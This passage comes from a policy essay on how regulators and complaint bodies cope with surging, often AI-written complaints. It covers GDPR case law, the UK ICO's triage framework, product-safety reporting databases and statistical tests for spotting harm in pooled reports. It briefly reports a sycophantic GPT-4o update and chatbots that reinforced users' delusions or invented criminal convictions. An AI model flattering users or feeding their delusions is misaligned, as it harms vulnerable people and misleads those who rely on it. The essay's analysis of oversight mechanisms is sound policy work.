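Scotland's public services ombudsman, the SPSO, is even more selective. Its *2025-26 Complaints statistics* list 6,075 closed complaints, of which 163 reached the investigation stage. The SPSO fully or partly upheld 81% of those, or about 2% of all the complaints it closed.

Treating every failed complaint as false would be a serious mistake, as figures from New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB), which investigates complaints about police misconduct, show. Its *Executive Director's Monthly Report* (2026) covers 5,716 cases closed in 2025. The board fully investigated 2,073 of them and found misconduct in 990 (48%). In 390 (19%), the evidence suggested that the alleged event had not happened. In another 364 the board could not tell, in 249 the event had happened but was within police guidelines, and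 in 80 the board could not identify the officer. Most of the cases it did not fully investigate were of a kind where it typically could not get a statement from the person concerned.

Similarly, about 43% of the vulnerability reports at curl earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Those senders had found a real fault but mistaken it for a vulnerability.

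Upheld rates also depend on how much evidence survives. Gotham Gazette reported that from 2017 to 2019 the New York board found misconduct in 31% of completed investigations with body-camera footage and 13% of those without any video. Cases with footage may differ in other ways, but some of the complaints without video were probably true but impossible to prove. In December 2025 the rates were 49% with video and 0% without, though the board's totals imply that only a handful of that month's cases lacked video. For complaints about AI, the equivalent evidence is the conversation log, which the company usually holds.

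The best measurement of how often unverified reports are true comes from medicine. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System accepts reports from anyone, even if the vaccine could not plausibly have caused the problem. *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster, Shay and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,991 reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, from December 2020 to August 2021. Physicians and public health staff reviewed medical records where they could get them and compared each case with a standard definition. They confirmed 1,626 reports, or 82%, as probable or definite myocarditis. Another 208 did not meet the definition, and 157 had too little information to judge.

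The reviewers checked the diagnosis, not whether the vaccine had caused it. An individual patient might have developed myocarditis anyway, and evidence about the cause came from comparing the number of cases with the number expected in people of the same age and sex. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that an open channel fills with false reports.

The 82% for myocarditis is a poor guide to complaints about AI, because myocarditis shows up in blood tests and heart scans, doctors were legally required to report serious cases, and the reviewers had special permission to see medical records. The clinicians in Morrin and colleagues' study had only written accounts of chatbot delusions, and often disagreed about them. There seems to be no comparable review of complaints about AI, so nobody knows whether the invented agency's 2% is too low or too high. A regulator that can demand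 conversation logs could find out by investigating a random sample of all the complaints it receives.

### Drawing lots

Random selection can also be a fair way to choose between cases. Staff may be able to tell a serious report from a trivial one, but they can't reliably tell a report with a 3% chance of being true from one with a 4% chance. If they rank thousands of similar reports anyway, the order may depend on how well each is written, and AI tools make writing quality an even worse guide to merit.

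mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, from a British civic technology charity, points to the British Academy as an example of an alternative. The academy scores applications and then chooses at random among those above a cut-off, which saves both sides the work of separating them further. The charity argues that a public body should decide openly what it will ration by, or it may favour people with more resources without meaning to.

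The invented agency could do the same after its flood of false reports. It might investigate the 300 gravest of its 5,140 flagged reports outright and draw lots for the remaining 840 places, which would give each of the other reports a 17% chance. The reports drawn would be a fair sample of that group, so the agency could estimate how many reports in the group were true. If it took complaints in order of arrival, it would learn less and would favour whoever could file fastest.

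The case for a lottery is weaker for complaints than for grants. A harmed person who loses the draw may lose the only chance of putting things right, which is worse than missing a grant opportunity, and bad luck is a poor reason to give someone with a valid complaint. A draw is easiest to defend when staff have removed the urgent cases and can't separate the rest. It also rewards people for entering more than once. Someone who filed five versions of the same complaint under different names would raise the chance of getting at least one investigated from 17% to about 61%, so the agency would have to find the duplicates before the draw.

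## First view: every complaint is owed an answer

A complaint body that ranks cases by expected benefit, or draws lots, decides in advance that some people with valid complaints will get nothing. Supporters of the first view think a public body has no right to make that decision.

People who hold this view argue that a law against misusing personal data gives each person a right they can claim against a company that misuses theirs, even if the harm is small. The company usually holds the evidence, so the complaint alone can't show whether the claim is good, and someone has to examine the case. The number of other people who complained that month doesn't affect whether this person was wronged. So when complaints rise, the government still has to examine each one, and it has to pay for more staff to do so.

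The argument depends most on the claim that only examining a complaint can show who is right. *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a good example. A prison employee complained that the Irish Prison Service had used security cameras to monitor staff and then used the footage in a disciplinary case. A reviewer taking only a quick look would probably have dismissed the complaint, because the Prison Service could point to the employment contract and to a written policy that allowed footage in investigations. But the employee had already admitted the conduct at issue in that case, and the Prison Service gave the commission no evidence that it still needed the footage. The commission issued a formal reprimand.

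The view's most powerful supporter is the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. Privacy groups such as noyb in Austria and the Open Rights Group in Britain also hold it. Ombudsmen tend to hold a weaker version. England's local government ombudsman, for example, assesses every complaint but fully investigates only about a fifth. Etherington (2026), in *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem*, sets out a similar minimum for regulators: they must consider every submission, however the sender produced it, but need not reply to every point.

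### The right to complain under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, puts this view into practice and gives complainants much stronger rights than the EU AI Act does. The UK kept a modified version after leaving the EU. Under Article 77, people can complain to a data protection authority if they believe an organisation has broken the law in handling their data. Article 57 requires the authority to handle the complaint, investigate it "to the extent appropriate" and report the outcome within a reasonable period. Complaining is free. If the authority ignores the complaint, or gives no news of it for three months, Article 78 lets the complainant go to court.

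The GDPR covers only some AI harms, because it protects personal data. If a chatbot falsely tells people that a man has a criminal conviction, he can complain that the company is processing false information about him. The Utah mother's complaint would have fit the GDPR poorly even if she had lived in Dublin, because the data belonged to her son and dangerous medical advice is not in itself a misuse of data.

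Her son might still have found Article 15 of the GDPR useful. It gives people a right of access to the data an organisation holds about them, which would probably include his conversations with ChatGPT. If the company refused, he could complain to the authority. Once he had the log, he could use it to support a complaint elsewhere. People already seem to use the right this way. Access requests were the subject of 42% of the GDPR complaints the Data Protection Commission received in 2025, and most of these arose from another dispute, such as a soured relationship with an employer, an argument over money or poor customer service.

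### What the Court of Justice requires

Whether an authority owes each complainant an answer in practice depends on how much investigation is "appropriate" and on who can review its decision. The CJEU addressed the second point in case C-26/22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had kept records of people's release from their remaining debts for longer than the public insolvency register did. The people affected challenged a data protection commissioner's refusal to act against the agency, according to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). noyb's *CJEU landmark rulings on “credit ranking” and review of DPAs* reports that the commissioner argued that a court could not review the merits of that refusal. Authorities in several countries had treated a complaint as a kind of petition, which an official should read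 but need not decide.

The court rejected this approach. It held that the complaints procedure must be able to protect the complainant's rights effectively, and that judges can review the content of an authority's decision. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) notes that the authority still has broad discretion over what to do about a breach.

In C-768/21, the court ruled that an authority need not fine a company, or use any other corrective power, every time it finds a breach. But the authority must act when action is appropriate, necessary and proportionate, and may hold back only in exceptional cases. Mishcon de Reya's *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2026), a letter from lawyers for a British privacy campaigner, quotes the court's example of such a case, in which a company ended the breach as soon as it knew and took steps to stop it happening again. A complainant is therefore owed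 a diligent examination and an outcome that a judge can review, but has no general right to have the company punished.

### Seventy-seven complaints in twenty months

The court considered repeated complaints from one person in C-416/23. In February 2020 a man known in the case as F R complained to Austria's data protection authority that a company had not answered his access request within a month. The authority refused to act on the complaint because it considered his requests excessive. Over about 20 months he had sent it 77 similar complaints about different organisations, and he regularly phoned to add facts and make new requests. Article 57(4) of the GDPR lets an authority charge a fee for "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests or refuse to act on them.

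An Austrian court overturned the refusal because the authority had not shown any abusive conduct. The authority appealed, and Austria's supreme administrative court asked the CJEU whether the number of complaints was enough to justify refusal. The CJEU ruled in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025) that it was not, since a person whose requests are ignored by 77 organisations may have good reason to make 77 complaints. To refuse, an authority must show that the person has an abusive intention, such as tying up its staff. Complaints about many organisations with which the person has no connection may help to show this, together with other evidence such as what the complaints say. The CJEU left the Austrian judges to decide whether F R had abused the system.

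The CJEU also held that EU countries must give authorities enough resources to process all the complaints they receive, and must increase those resources if people complain more. An authority therefore cannot refuse someone's frequent complaints because they take staff time away from other people's.

This prevents an authority from dismissing a stubborn person with real grievances as a nuisance. But it offers very little protection against flooding. In the surges that Schmitz and colleagues studied, most people acted in good faith. If 40,000 people each use a chatbot to write one sincere complaint, none of them is abusing the system, and the authority must examine every complaint.

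DLA Piper's *CJEU rules that a single DSAR can be refused as abusive* (2026) describes a later ruling that applies the test of intent to a single request. A company may refuse even a person's first access request if the person's aim is to engineer a claim for compensation. This helps with the occasional bad-faith request, but the company has to prove the motive, and it can learn little about that from a fluent letter written by a chatbot.

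### What the duty costs two regulators

The Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024. These include requests for advice, and 3,385 of them went on to its complaint-handling process. The commission concluded 2,569 complaints that year, but 1,691 of those had arrived before 2025. It therefore concluded 878 of the new complaints, about a quarter, within the year. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025, many of whom did other work, such as investigating large technology companies. Its budget rose by about 4%, to €29.12 million.

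The commission says that many complainants had used AI, which made their documents longer and more complex. It accepts that AI tools can help people write clearly but warns that they often produce inaccurate or invalid requests, which can make it harder for people to use their rights. Its commissioners have since asked people to "submit something short and to the point", according to *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026). The commission does not say how much of the 45% rise was due to AI, and its figures cover all data protection complaints, not just those about AI.

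Complaints rose even faster in the UK. The regulator there, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expected between 45,000 and 55,000 data protection complaints in the year to March 2026. It received 76,743, up from 42,315 the year before, according to the ICO's *Performance overview*. The ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026) shows how it was coping by the end of that year:

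| | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 12,001 | 22,680 |
| Open cases at the end of the quarter | 16,454 | 31,321 |
| Average age of open cases | 74 days | 124 days |
| Answered within 90 days (target: 80%) | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| Answered within six months (target: 90%) | 97.6% | 67.6% |
| Staff, full-time equivalent, all duties | 1,011 | 1,050 |

Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues report in *The ICO at a turning point* that the ICO attributes the rise to people knowing more about their rights. They also point out that the delays give a company facing a complaint more time to put its affairs in order before anyone looks. That may be good for other customers, but it could make it harder to establish what happened to the person who complained.

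### Who gets attention in a queue

Critics of the duty argue that long waits also deny people justice. The ICO's *Data protection complaint handling approach* (2025), a draft assessment of its plans for reform, describes an old system in which staff took most cases in date order and had no consistent way to spot the serious ones, so a grave complaint could wait behind trivial ones. Complainants waited about 26 weeks on average for an outcome. If the Utah mother's complaint had been in that queue, her son could have been without his medication for half a year before anyone replied.

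A duty to answer everyone can also favour the people who push hardest. As delays grew, the ICO received significantly more requests to speed up cases and more complaints about slowness, and dealing with them took staff away from the original complaints. Chatbots make this pressure easier to apply. Etherington notes that complainants can now produce several rounds of detailed argument almost instantly, while a regulator still has to read and check each one. A person who is ill or confused and writes only once may wait longest.

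Supporters can reply that the government should fund the duty it created, and the CJEU agrees. This is a strong legal answer, but it does little for people who are waiting now. Ireland's 4% budget increase came in a year when cases rose by 45%, and the ICO treated funding as outside the scope of its consultation on reform.

A more practical reply is that examining a complaint need not take long. The English Court of Appeal accepted this in 2023, in a case that Coppel recounts in *The Information Commissioner's discretion to determine complaints*. A financial institution had refused an access request from a man named Delo. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told him that the institution had probably complied with the law and that the ICO would do no more. The court held that this was enough. The ICO must receive and consider each complaint, but it may then decide how much further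 to investigate, and it can say whether a breach is likely without deciding whether one occurred.

Regulators can also narrow the issues, supply templates and set reasonable page limits, as Etherington suggests. All these measures make the duty manageable, but they also make the answers somewhat less accurate. For example, an official giving a quick view of the Irish prison case might well have said that the employer had probably complied.

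Some respondents to the ICO's consultation made a different argument for examining small complaints. One cited behavioural economics research suggesting that the certainty of enforcement matters more than its severity. If a regulator announces that it will not investigate low-harm complaints, companies learn which breaches they can get away with. The ICO rejected this, arguing that faster action on serious cases would give companies more reason to comply. The critics' prediction is plausible, and the ICO's quarterly figures on complaints about each organisation may eventually help test it.

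### The UK's partial retreat

Since 19 June 2026, UK law has given people a right to complain directly to the organisation that handled their data. The organisation must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days, then investigate and respond without undue delay. The ICO's *Data protection framework* recommends but does not require that people do this before going to the regulator. In its consultation, the ICO said that under the new duty organisations would settle more complaints without its involvement. But Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework* says that the regulator also expects a significant increase in complaints from people who are dissatisfied with the organisation's response.

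Going to the company first makes sense for many AI complaints. If a chatbot generates false claims that someone has a criminal conviction, the company can correct the error sooner than a regulator with 31,321 open cases can. Going to the company first makes less sense when it disputes the facts and holds all the evidence.

The larger change is in how the ICO chooses cases. Under the framework, which it introduced in February 2026 and updated that summer, staff look more closely at a complaint if it involves serious harm, vulnerable people, large numbers of people or data people had to provide. They also consider the ICO's priorities and the public interest. They are less likely to look closely if the organisation has fixed the problem or seems to have complied with the law. Staff may record other complaints "for information purposes" without contacting the organisation. When demand is high,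 even some high-harm cases may have to wait.

In one of the ICO's examples of high harm, a school emails a child's medical details to all parents. In an example of moderate harm, an employer wrongly tells another employer that someone has a criminal conviction, but corrects the mistake within a month. The harm from a chatbot that invents a conviction might also count as moderate if the company corrects it quickly, even though the person may never find out who read the false claim.

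Campaigners argue that recording a complaint is not the same as investigating it. The Open Rights Group's *ORG response to Consultation on the ICO’s approach to data protection complaint* objects that the ICO could close a case even when the breach is obvious. In June 2026, the Good Law Project threatened to sue if the ICO used the framework to ignore valid complaints (*We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints*). The ICO replied that its initial sorting legally counts as an investigation and that it has to focus its limited resources on the greatest risks, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*.

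The Delo judgment partly supports each side. It clearly allows the ICO to stop after a first look, and to treat closing one complaint while using it in a wider inquiry as an "outcome". But the ICO told Delo that the institution had probably complied. Mishcon de Reya argues that the ICO cannot form such a view if it shelves a complaint because the harm seems small, since the size of the harm does not show whether anyone broke the law. This is the campaigners' best point. The ICO could largely meet it by adding a sentence to each closing letter on whether a breach seems likely, although that would take up some of the time the framework is meant to save.

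Complaints that staff only record can still matter if there are enough of them. According to Baker McKenzie, twelve complaints about one organisation in a month will prompt the ICO to look for a pattern. A chatbot company with millions of British users could receive twelve without doing anything unusual, while a small recruitment firm with biased software might never receive that many. Before it settled on that number, the ICO said it would not necessarily reopen individual cases when an organisation reached the threshold. Twelve people could therefore expose a fault in a company's system without any of them learning whether the company had broken the law in their own case.

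## Second view: treat reports as data, not as cases

On the second view, a body that receives thousands of unverified reports should use them to find faulty products and should not try to settle each one. Product safety agencies have worked this way for decades. The ICO partly follows this approach when it looks for a pattern after twelve complaints about one organisation.

The main argument is that many reports together can show something that none could show alone. Even with a record of every conversation, the Utah mother could hardly have proved that ChatGPT was making her son's delusions worse. But suppose people report delusions six times as often about one chatbot as about its competitors. People fall ill whichever chatbot they use, so the difference needs another explanation, and the chatbot's design is an obvious one. The same applies to unfair treatment. Dai, Gradu and colleagues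 (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, point out that people may not know whether their experience was a problem until they can compare it with other people's.

The agency also doesn't have to find out which reports are true. If half of the delusion reports about each chatbot are mistaken, the ratio between the chatbots is still six. The comparison fails only if people report on one chatbot differently from the others, for example because its users are more likely to complain. The agency can often judge this more easily than whether a single story is true, but if it judges wrongly, it may blame a safe product or clear a dangerous one.

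### Cars, consumer products and medicines

*Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how the agency handles complaints from vehicle owners. Staff read every complaint, record the model, year and faulty part, and publish it without the owner's name. They then compare the number of complaints and the severity of the outcomes with the number of vehicles built and how long those have been on the road. Thirty reports of failed steering would be alarming for a model that sold 5,000 cars but much less so for one that sold 500,000. NHTSA therefore has no set number of complaints that triggers an investigation.

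If NHTSA staff suspect a trend that could endanger people, they open an investigation and obtain the manufacturer's records of complaints, crashes, injuries and warranty claims. NHTSA can order a recall, but if the manufacturer fights the order in court, NHTSA has to prove the defect. The agency uses owners' complaints mainly to decide what to investigate.

Few complaints lead directly to an investigation. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* list 76,304 complaints and 38 new investigations between April 2025 and March 2026, or one investigation for about every 2,000 complaints. One investigation can cover every car of a model, so this ratio doesn't necessarily mean that complaints are neglected. But staff can read every complaint and still miss the pattern, as they did for years with General Motors' deadly ignition switch.

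The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which covers thousands of types of household product, also publishes reports it has not verified, but first gives the manufacturer a chance to respond. Under *15 USC 2055a*, a report must describe the product and the harm, name the manufacturer and include the sender's contact details. The sender must also confirm that the report is true to the best of their knowledge and agree to its publication. "Harm" includes a risk of injury, so people can report a dangerous product before it hurts anyone.

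The CPSC then has five business days, where practicable, to send the report to the manufacturer. Ten business days later it publishes the report on its website, SaferProducts.gov, with any comments the manufacturer wants to make public. The website must carry a notice that the CPSC does not guarantee the reports' accuracy. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the CPSC does not publish anonymous reports, which makes it harder for a competitor to plant a false report.

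A manufacturer can object that a report is materially inaccurate, meaning wrong in a way that would affect a reasonable consumer's decision about the product. The manufacturer has to prove this, and the CPSC prefers correcting a report to excluding it. The CPSC must also correct or remove duplicates it finds in the database.

This procedure partly answers the objection that a public database of AI complaints would spread false accusations, because readers would see the company's reply next to the accusation. But an AI company would often struggle to write a useful reply. The CPSC gives the manufacturer the sender's name only with the sender's written consent. A toy company can examine the toy without knowing who bought it, but OpenAI could not find the Utah conversations without knowing whose account they were in. Even if it found them, it could hardly publish the man's private conversations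 to answer his mother's complaint.

The procedure also requires staff. Former employees of the Consumer Product Safety Commission fear that the agency is weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*.

Medicine regulators accept unverified reports too. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run the vaccine reporting system that received the myocarditis reports. The FDA collects reports about drugs in a similar way. Staff first look for side effects that people report unusually often, then seek better evidence about those. The physicians who confirmed 82% of the myocarditis reports were working on the second step. They could read medical records because they were checking about 2,000 reports of a single condition.

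### How noise can hide a pattern

An agency that doesn't know how many people use a product can still compare reports with other reports. It looks for disproportionality, meaning that a harm makes up a larger share of the reports on one product or group than expected from comparison figures. Drug safety analysts often measure this with the proportional reporting ratio, which is the harm's share of reports on one product divided by its share of reports on all other products.

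Suppose an agency has 1,000 reports on chatbot A, 40 of which mention delusions, and 9,000 reports on other chatbots, 60 of which do. That means 4% of the reports on A mention delusions, six times the rate of about 0.67% for the others. If A were like the others, the agency would expect about seven such reports on it, so 40 is far too many to be a coincidence.

Then A's owner raises its prices, and 9,000 people report that they can't cancel their subscriptions. Nothing has changed for the people with delusions, but their reports now make up only 0.4% of all reports about A.

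| | Reports of delusions | All reports | Share | Ratio to other chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other chatbots | 60 | 9,000 | 0.67% | – |
| Chatbot A | 40 | 1,000 | 4% | 6 |
| Chatbot A after 9,000 billing reports | 40 | 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.6 |

A ratio of 0.6 makes A look safer than its competitors. Drug safety analysts call this masking. It can happen without bad faith, since all 9,000 billing reports may be true. A flood of reports can also cause the opposite mistake. If the 9,000 billing reports had been about the other chatbots, A's ratio would have doubled to 12, even though A would have been no more dangerous.

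Staff can avoid this by comparing only reports of the same broad kind, such as billing problems or psychological harm. But sorting reports correctly can be difficult, judging by the FTC's files. For example, one reader might put the complaint about ChatGPT's invented hiring process under fraud, while others might put it under psychological harm or wrong information.

A high ratio can also arise by chance when there are few reports. If A had only 100 reports and four mentioned delusions, the ratio would again be 6, and the probability of four or more by chance would be about 1 in 200. An agency that follows 50 kinds of harm across 20 chatbots makes 1,000 comparisons. If they all had numbers like these, about five would look this alarming by chance. The agency therefore has to demand stronger evidence as it makes more comparisons, or treat each alarm only as a reason to look further.

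### Duplicates and publicity

One incident can produce several reports. If a man becomes delusional, he, his mother and his doctor may each report it. If half of the 40 reports on chatbot A were repeats, removing them would lower the ratio from 6 to about 3. A ratio of 3 would still be worth investigating, but if there were fewer reports, duplicates could create the whole pattern.

Agencies have usually found duplicate reports by looking for matching details. This will be harder with AI complaints, because a person may complain about the same incident in several places, and a chatbot can word each complaint differently. A conversation log would help, since two reports with the same log almost certainly describe the same incident. Staff should link such reports instead of deleting one, because a mother who reports the same incident as her son may have seen things he left out.

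Publicity also affects who reports and when. Suppose a newspaper describes a man whom chatbot A drove to a breakdown, and 60 more of its users then report their own delusions from the previous year. The ratio jumps from 6 to about 14, even though A has not become more dangerous. The new reports may all be true. People often need to hear about someone else's experience before they connect their own with a product, so ignoring reports that follow a news story would discard real evidence. But the agency shouldn't conclude from the jump that the problem has become worse, or that A is much more dangerous than a competitor that no newspaper has written about.

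It would help to record the date of the harm and the chatbot's version, as well as the date of the report. The Utah mother complained a month before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so an agency that counted her report with those from late April would have treated two possible faults as one.

### Testing reports as they arrive

Dai, Gradu and colleagues developed a test for whether a product harms some groups of users more than others. It checks whether a group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the users. Suppose young men are 10% of a chatbot's users but send 17.5% of the reports about delusions, or 1.75 times their share. They may suffer more delusions, or they may just be readier to report them:

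$$\frac{\text{group's share of reports}}{\text{group's share of users}} = \text{relative risk} \times \text{relative reporting}$$

Relative risk is how often the group suffers the harm compared with the average user. Relative reporting is how many reports, including mistaken ones, the group sends for each case of harm, again compared with the average. The equation follows from Bayes' rule. Its left side equals how often a member of the group reports compared with the average user, which depends on how often the harm happens and how many reports each case produces.

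The reports alone can't separate relative risk from relative reporting, so the agency has to assume a limit on one of them. If young men send at most 1.25 times as many reports per case as the average user, their relative risk is at least 1.75 divided by 1.25, or 1.4, which means they suffer delusions at least 40% more often than average. If they might send 1.75 times as many reports per case, the lower limit falls to 1, and the reports no longer show that their risk is above average. A regulator could estimate the reporting ratio better by surveying a random sample of users about what happened to them and whether they reported it.

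The agency will want to know about a pattern as early as possible, so it will check after every new report. If it uses an ordinary statistical test, enough checks will eventually produce a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which control the risk of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the agency checks.

One version works like a series of bets. Suppose the agency wants to know whether young men, still 10% of users, send more than 20% of the reports. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. Each report from a young man multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If young men send exactly 20% of the reports, the gambler breaks even on average, so the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290. If young men send half the reports, the gambler will typically reach $290 after about 50 reports, and the agency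 can raise the alarm. The real test also adjusts the size of each bet based on earlier reports.

The figure of 290 comes from the researchers' main example, reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex and accepted a 10% chance of wrongly flagging any group, and 29 divided by 0.1 is 290. They looked for groups with more than twice their share of reports. They reasoned that no group was likely to send mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate for all reports, so a group above that level must include some real cases.

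They then ran the test on the reports in the order they arrived. The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Two other versions flagged the same group after 34 and 69 reports, although the faster one has a weaker guarantee against false alarms. Published studies confirmed only later that young men were most at risk. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting version raised an alarm within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles, so the early alarm was not just a lucky result of the original order.

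This is impressive, but the researchers already knew which harm to look for. They selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, and they suggest a real agency might have done the same after doctors described the first cases in early 2021. Without a suspected harm, masking would affect this test too. Suppose young men are 10% of users but send 40 of 100 reports about delusions, four times their share. If nobody separates these from 900 billing reports sent by a typical mix of users, young men account for only 130 of the 1,000 reports, or 1.3 times their share.

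The test also can't show that the product caused the difference, since young men might get myocarditis more often than other people anyway. As with the vaccine, an agency studying chatbots would need to know how many cases to expect without the product, so it would need figures on delusions among people who don't use chatbots.

### What happens when many reports are wrong

The vaccine data can't show how well the test works when some reports are bad, because nobody knows exactly which ones were bad. To measure this, Dai and colleagues used 2019 records of mortgage applications to three large US lenders. They counted a rejection as a harm if the applicant's debts were low compared with their income. The records showed how often this happened to each of 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age. The researchers then simulated reports from rejected applicants. In one simulation, those with healthy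 finances were the most likely to report. In another, everyone reported, and in a third, those with the weakest finances were the most likely to report.

The table gives average results for the betting version. The "factor" is how far a group's share of reports had to exceed its share of applicants before the test flagged it. The relative risk is the true figure for the first group flagged.

| Who reported most | Reports needed at factor 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports needed at factor 1.8 | Relative risk |
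|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All rejected applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with the weakest finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Even when most reports came from people with weak finances, the test usually found a group that did fare worse. This is better than the mathematical guarantee, since some groups sent up to 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average, far more than a factor of 1.2 or 1.8 allows for. But alarms also came faster when the reports were worse, so an agency shouldn't treat a fast alarm as a sign of good evidence. One of the other versions did much worse. At a factor of 1.6, with reports mainly from people with weak finances, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, hardly higher than anyone else's.

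A higher factor gives stronger evidence but can require many more reports. At 1.8, the betting version needed more than 16,000 reports on average when people with healthy finances reported most, and one of its 100 runs raised no alarm within 40,000. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low factor and raising it later, which their method allows without a restart. That seems sensible if the early alarm leads only to a closer look, but a company could reasonably object if a regulator published it as a finding of discrimination.

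The simulation also assumed more reports from the lenders' customers than any AI complaint channel has yet received. The test needs hundreds of reports about one harm, so the FTC's 93 complaints about ChatGPT would have been too few for it to be of much use.

### Only the companies know how many people use their products

Both examples depended on knowing who used the product. For the vaccines, the researchers used CDC figures that counted recipients by age and by sex, but not by both together. They therefore had to estimate the number of vaccinated young men by assuming that men made up the same share of vaccinated people in every age group. The mortgage example used records that lenders supply to the US government, which publishes them.

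No comparable figures exist for chatbots. In the earlier example, an agency had 40 reports of delusions on chatbot A and 60 on the others. Suppose all the chatbots together have 200 million users. If A has 20 million of them, its users report delusions six times as often as users of the other chatbots. If A has 120 million, its users report them less than half as often. So whether A looks dangerous depends on how many users it has. Counting reports per user also avoids the masking problem, because 9,000 billing complaints don't change the number of users or the number of delusion reports.

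AI companies hold much of this information. OpenAI, for example, had to count both users and conversations to estimate how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But companies publish little of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index of how transparent AI developers are about their models. Developers scored 15% on average for information about how people use the models and what effects they have, the lowest score for any area.

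A regulator could require each large chatbot company to report how many people used each version of its model every month, and for how long. Length of use matters because someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day is far more likely to encounter a fault than someone who asks it for a recipe. These totals would reveal little about any individual. Figures by age, sex or health would be more useful for finding vulnerable groups, but companies may not have them, and to get them they would have to collect sensitive data about every user.

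Use is harder to measure for models that anyone can download, because the developer may not know who runs them. Bommasani and colleagues suggest getting figures from the services that host such models, which can count downloads or users. A download count would still be a poor substitute for a user count, since one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

### A proposal for pooled reports about AI

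Jessica Dai and two of her co-authors on the test have proposed using reports about AI systems in this way. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a channel with three parts. People affected by a particular AI system report what happened to them. Whoever runs the channel combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves. Certain results then lead to action, such as withdrawing a new version. In June 2025, Dai and her colleagues knew of no publicly documented channel for AI in mainstream use that did all three.

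Most existing collections lack at least one part. The AI Incident Database mostly contains news stories about many different systems, so it can't show how often one chatbot fails. The CFPB gets answers for individual complainants. Dai and colleagues argue that it does too little with the complaints as a whole, though other researchers have found troubling trends in them.

Dai and colleagues' main example is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI had not caught the problem before release, but many users posted examples on X, and the company withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. Likes and reposts were a crude way of combining reports. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives with severe delusions that seemed to involve ChatGPT. By June, Dai and colleagues had seen no comparable public response from OpenAI. They suspect this was partly because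 Reddit presents individual stories and does less to show how common a problem is. That may be true, but as they acknowledge, the delusions were also a harder problem than one bad update. Sycophancy was easy to notice and often funny, so it was well suited to social media. A fault that affects a few people in ways they are ashamed to describe needs a proper reporting channel.

Choosing who should run the channel is difficult. The AI company knows when it changed its product and can fix a fault immediately, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. A business customer is sometimes better placed. A hospital might learn from its doctors and patients that an AI note-taking tool keeps making mistakes in appointments about pregnancy complications. The hospital could warn its staff that day and press the supplier to fix the tool. A government agency or charity is more independent,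 but it has less information and can't change the product. Charities also run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension that let people check delivery workers' pay and no longer exists.

Outsiders have had some success. The Fairfare project collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers and produced statistics that helped bring about legislation. The Mozilla Foundation collected reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching and found that the problem was worse for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its recommendations as a result. Evidence from an outside channel may therefore need a regulator's backing.

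Bommasani and colleagues recommend a government system that combines compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. They would begin with a narrow list of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have risked hiding useful reports among irrelevant ones. The arithmetic of masking is another reason for a narrow list. But one of the best reasons to invite public reports is to learn about harms that nobody has listed, and a narrow definition could exclude the Utah mother's case, as California's SB 53 almost certainly does. It would be better to accept a wide range of reports and analyse each kind separately, although sorting them would take more staff.

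All of this assumes that people report in good faith. Someone who wants to damage a competitor could deliberately create a false pattern, which is a more serious threat to pooled reports than honest mistakes.

### What the person who reports gets

The main objection to this view is that it uses harmed people as a source of information and gives them nothing in return. NHTSA tells people that, because of its limited resources, "we cannot respond to every complaint." A driver who wants help with a dangerous car may find this hard to accept. The objection is stronger for AI because a report may contain someone's most private conversations.

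Supporters can reply that the person gets a safer product. In a recall, the manufacturer must write to every registered owner and fix the fault for free. People who never complained benefit as much as those who did. An AI company can do this even faster, since withdrawing a bad version changes the product for everyone at once. The Utah mother wanted the dangerous advice to stop, and a correction to ChatGPT could have stopped it without anyone ruling on her complaint.

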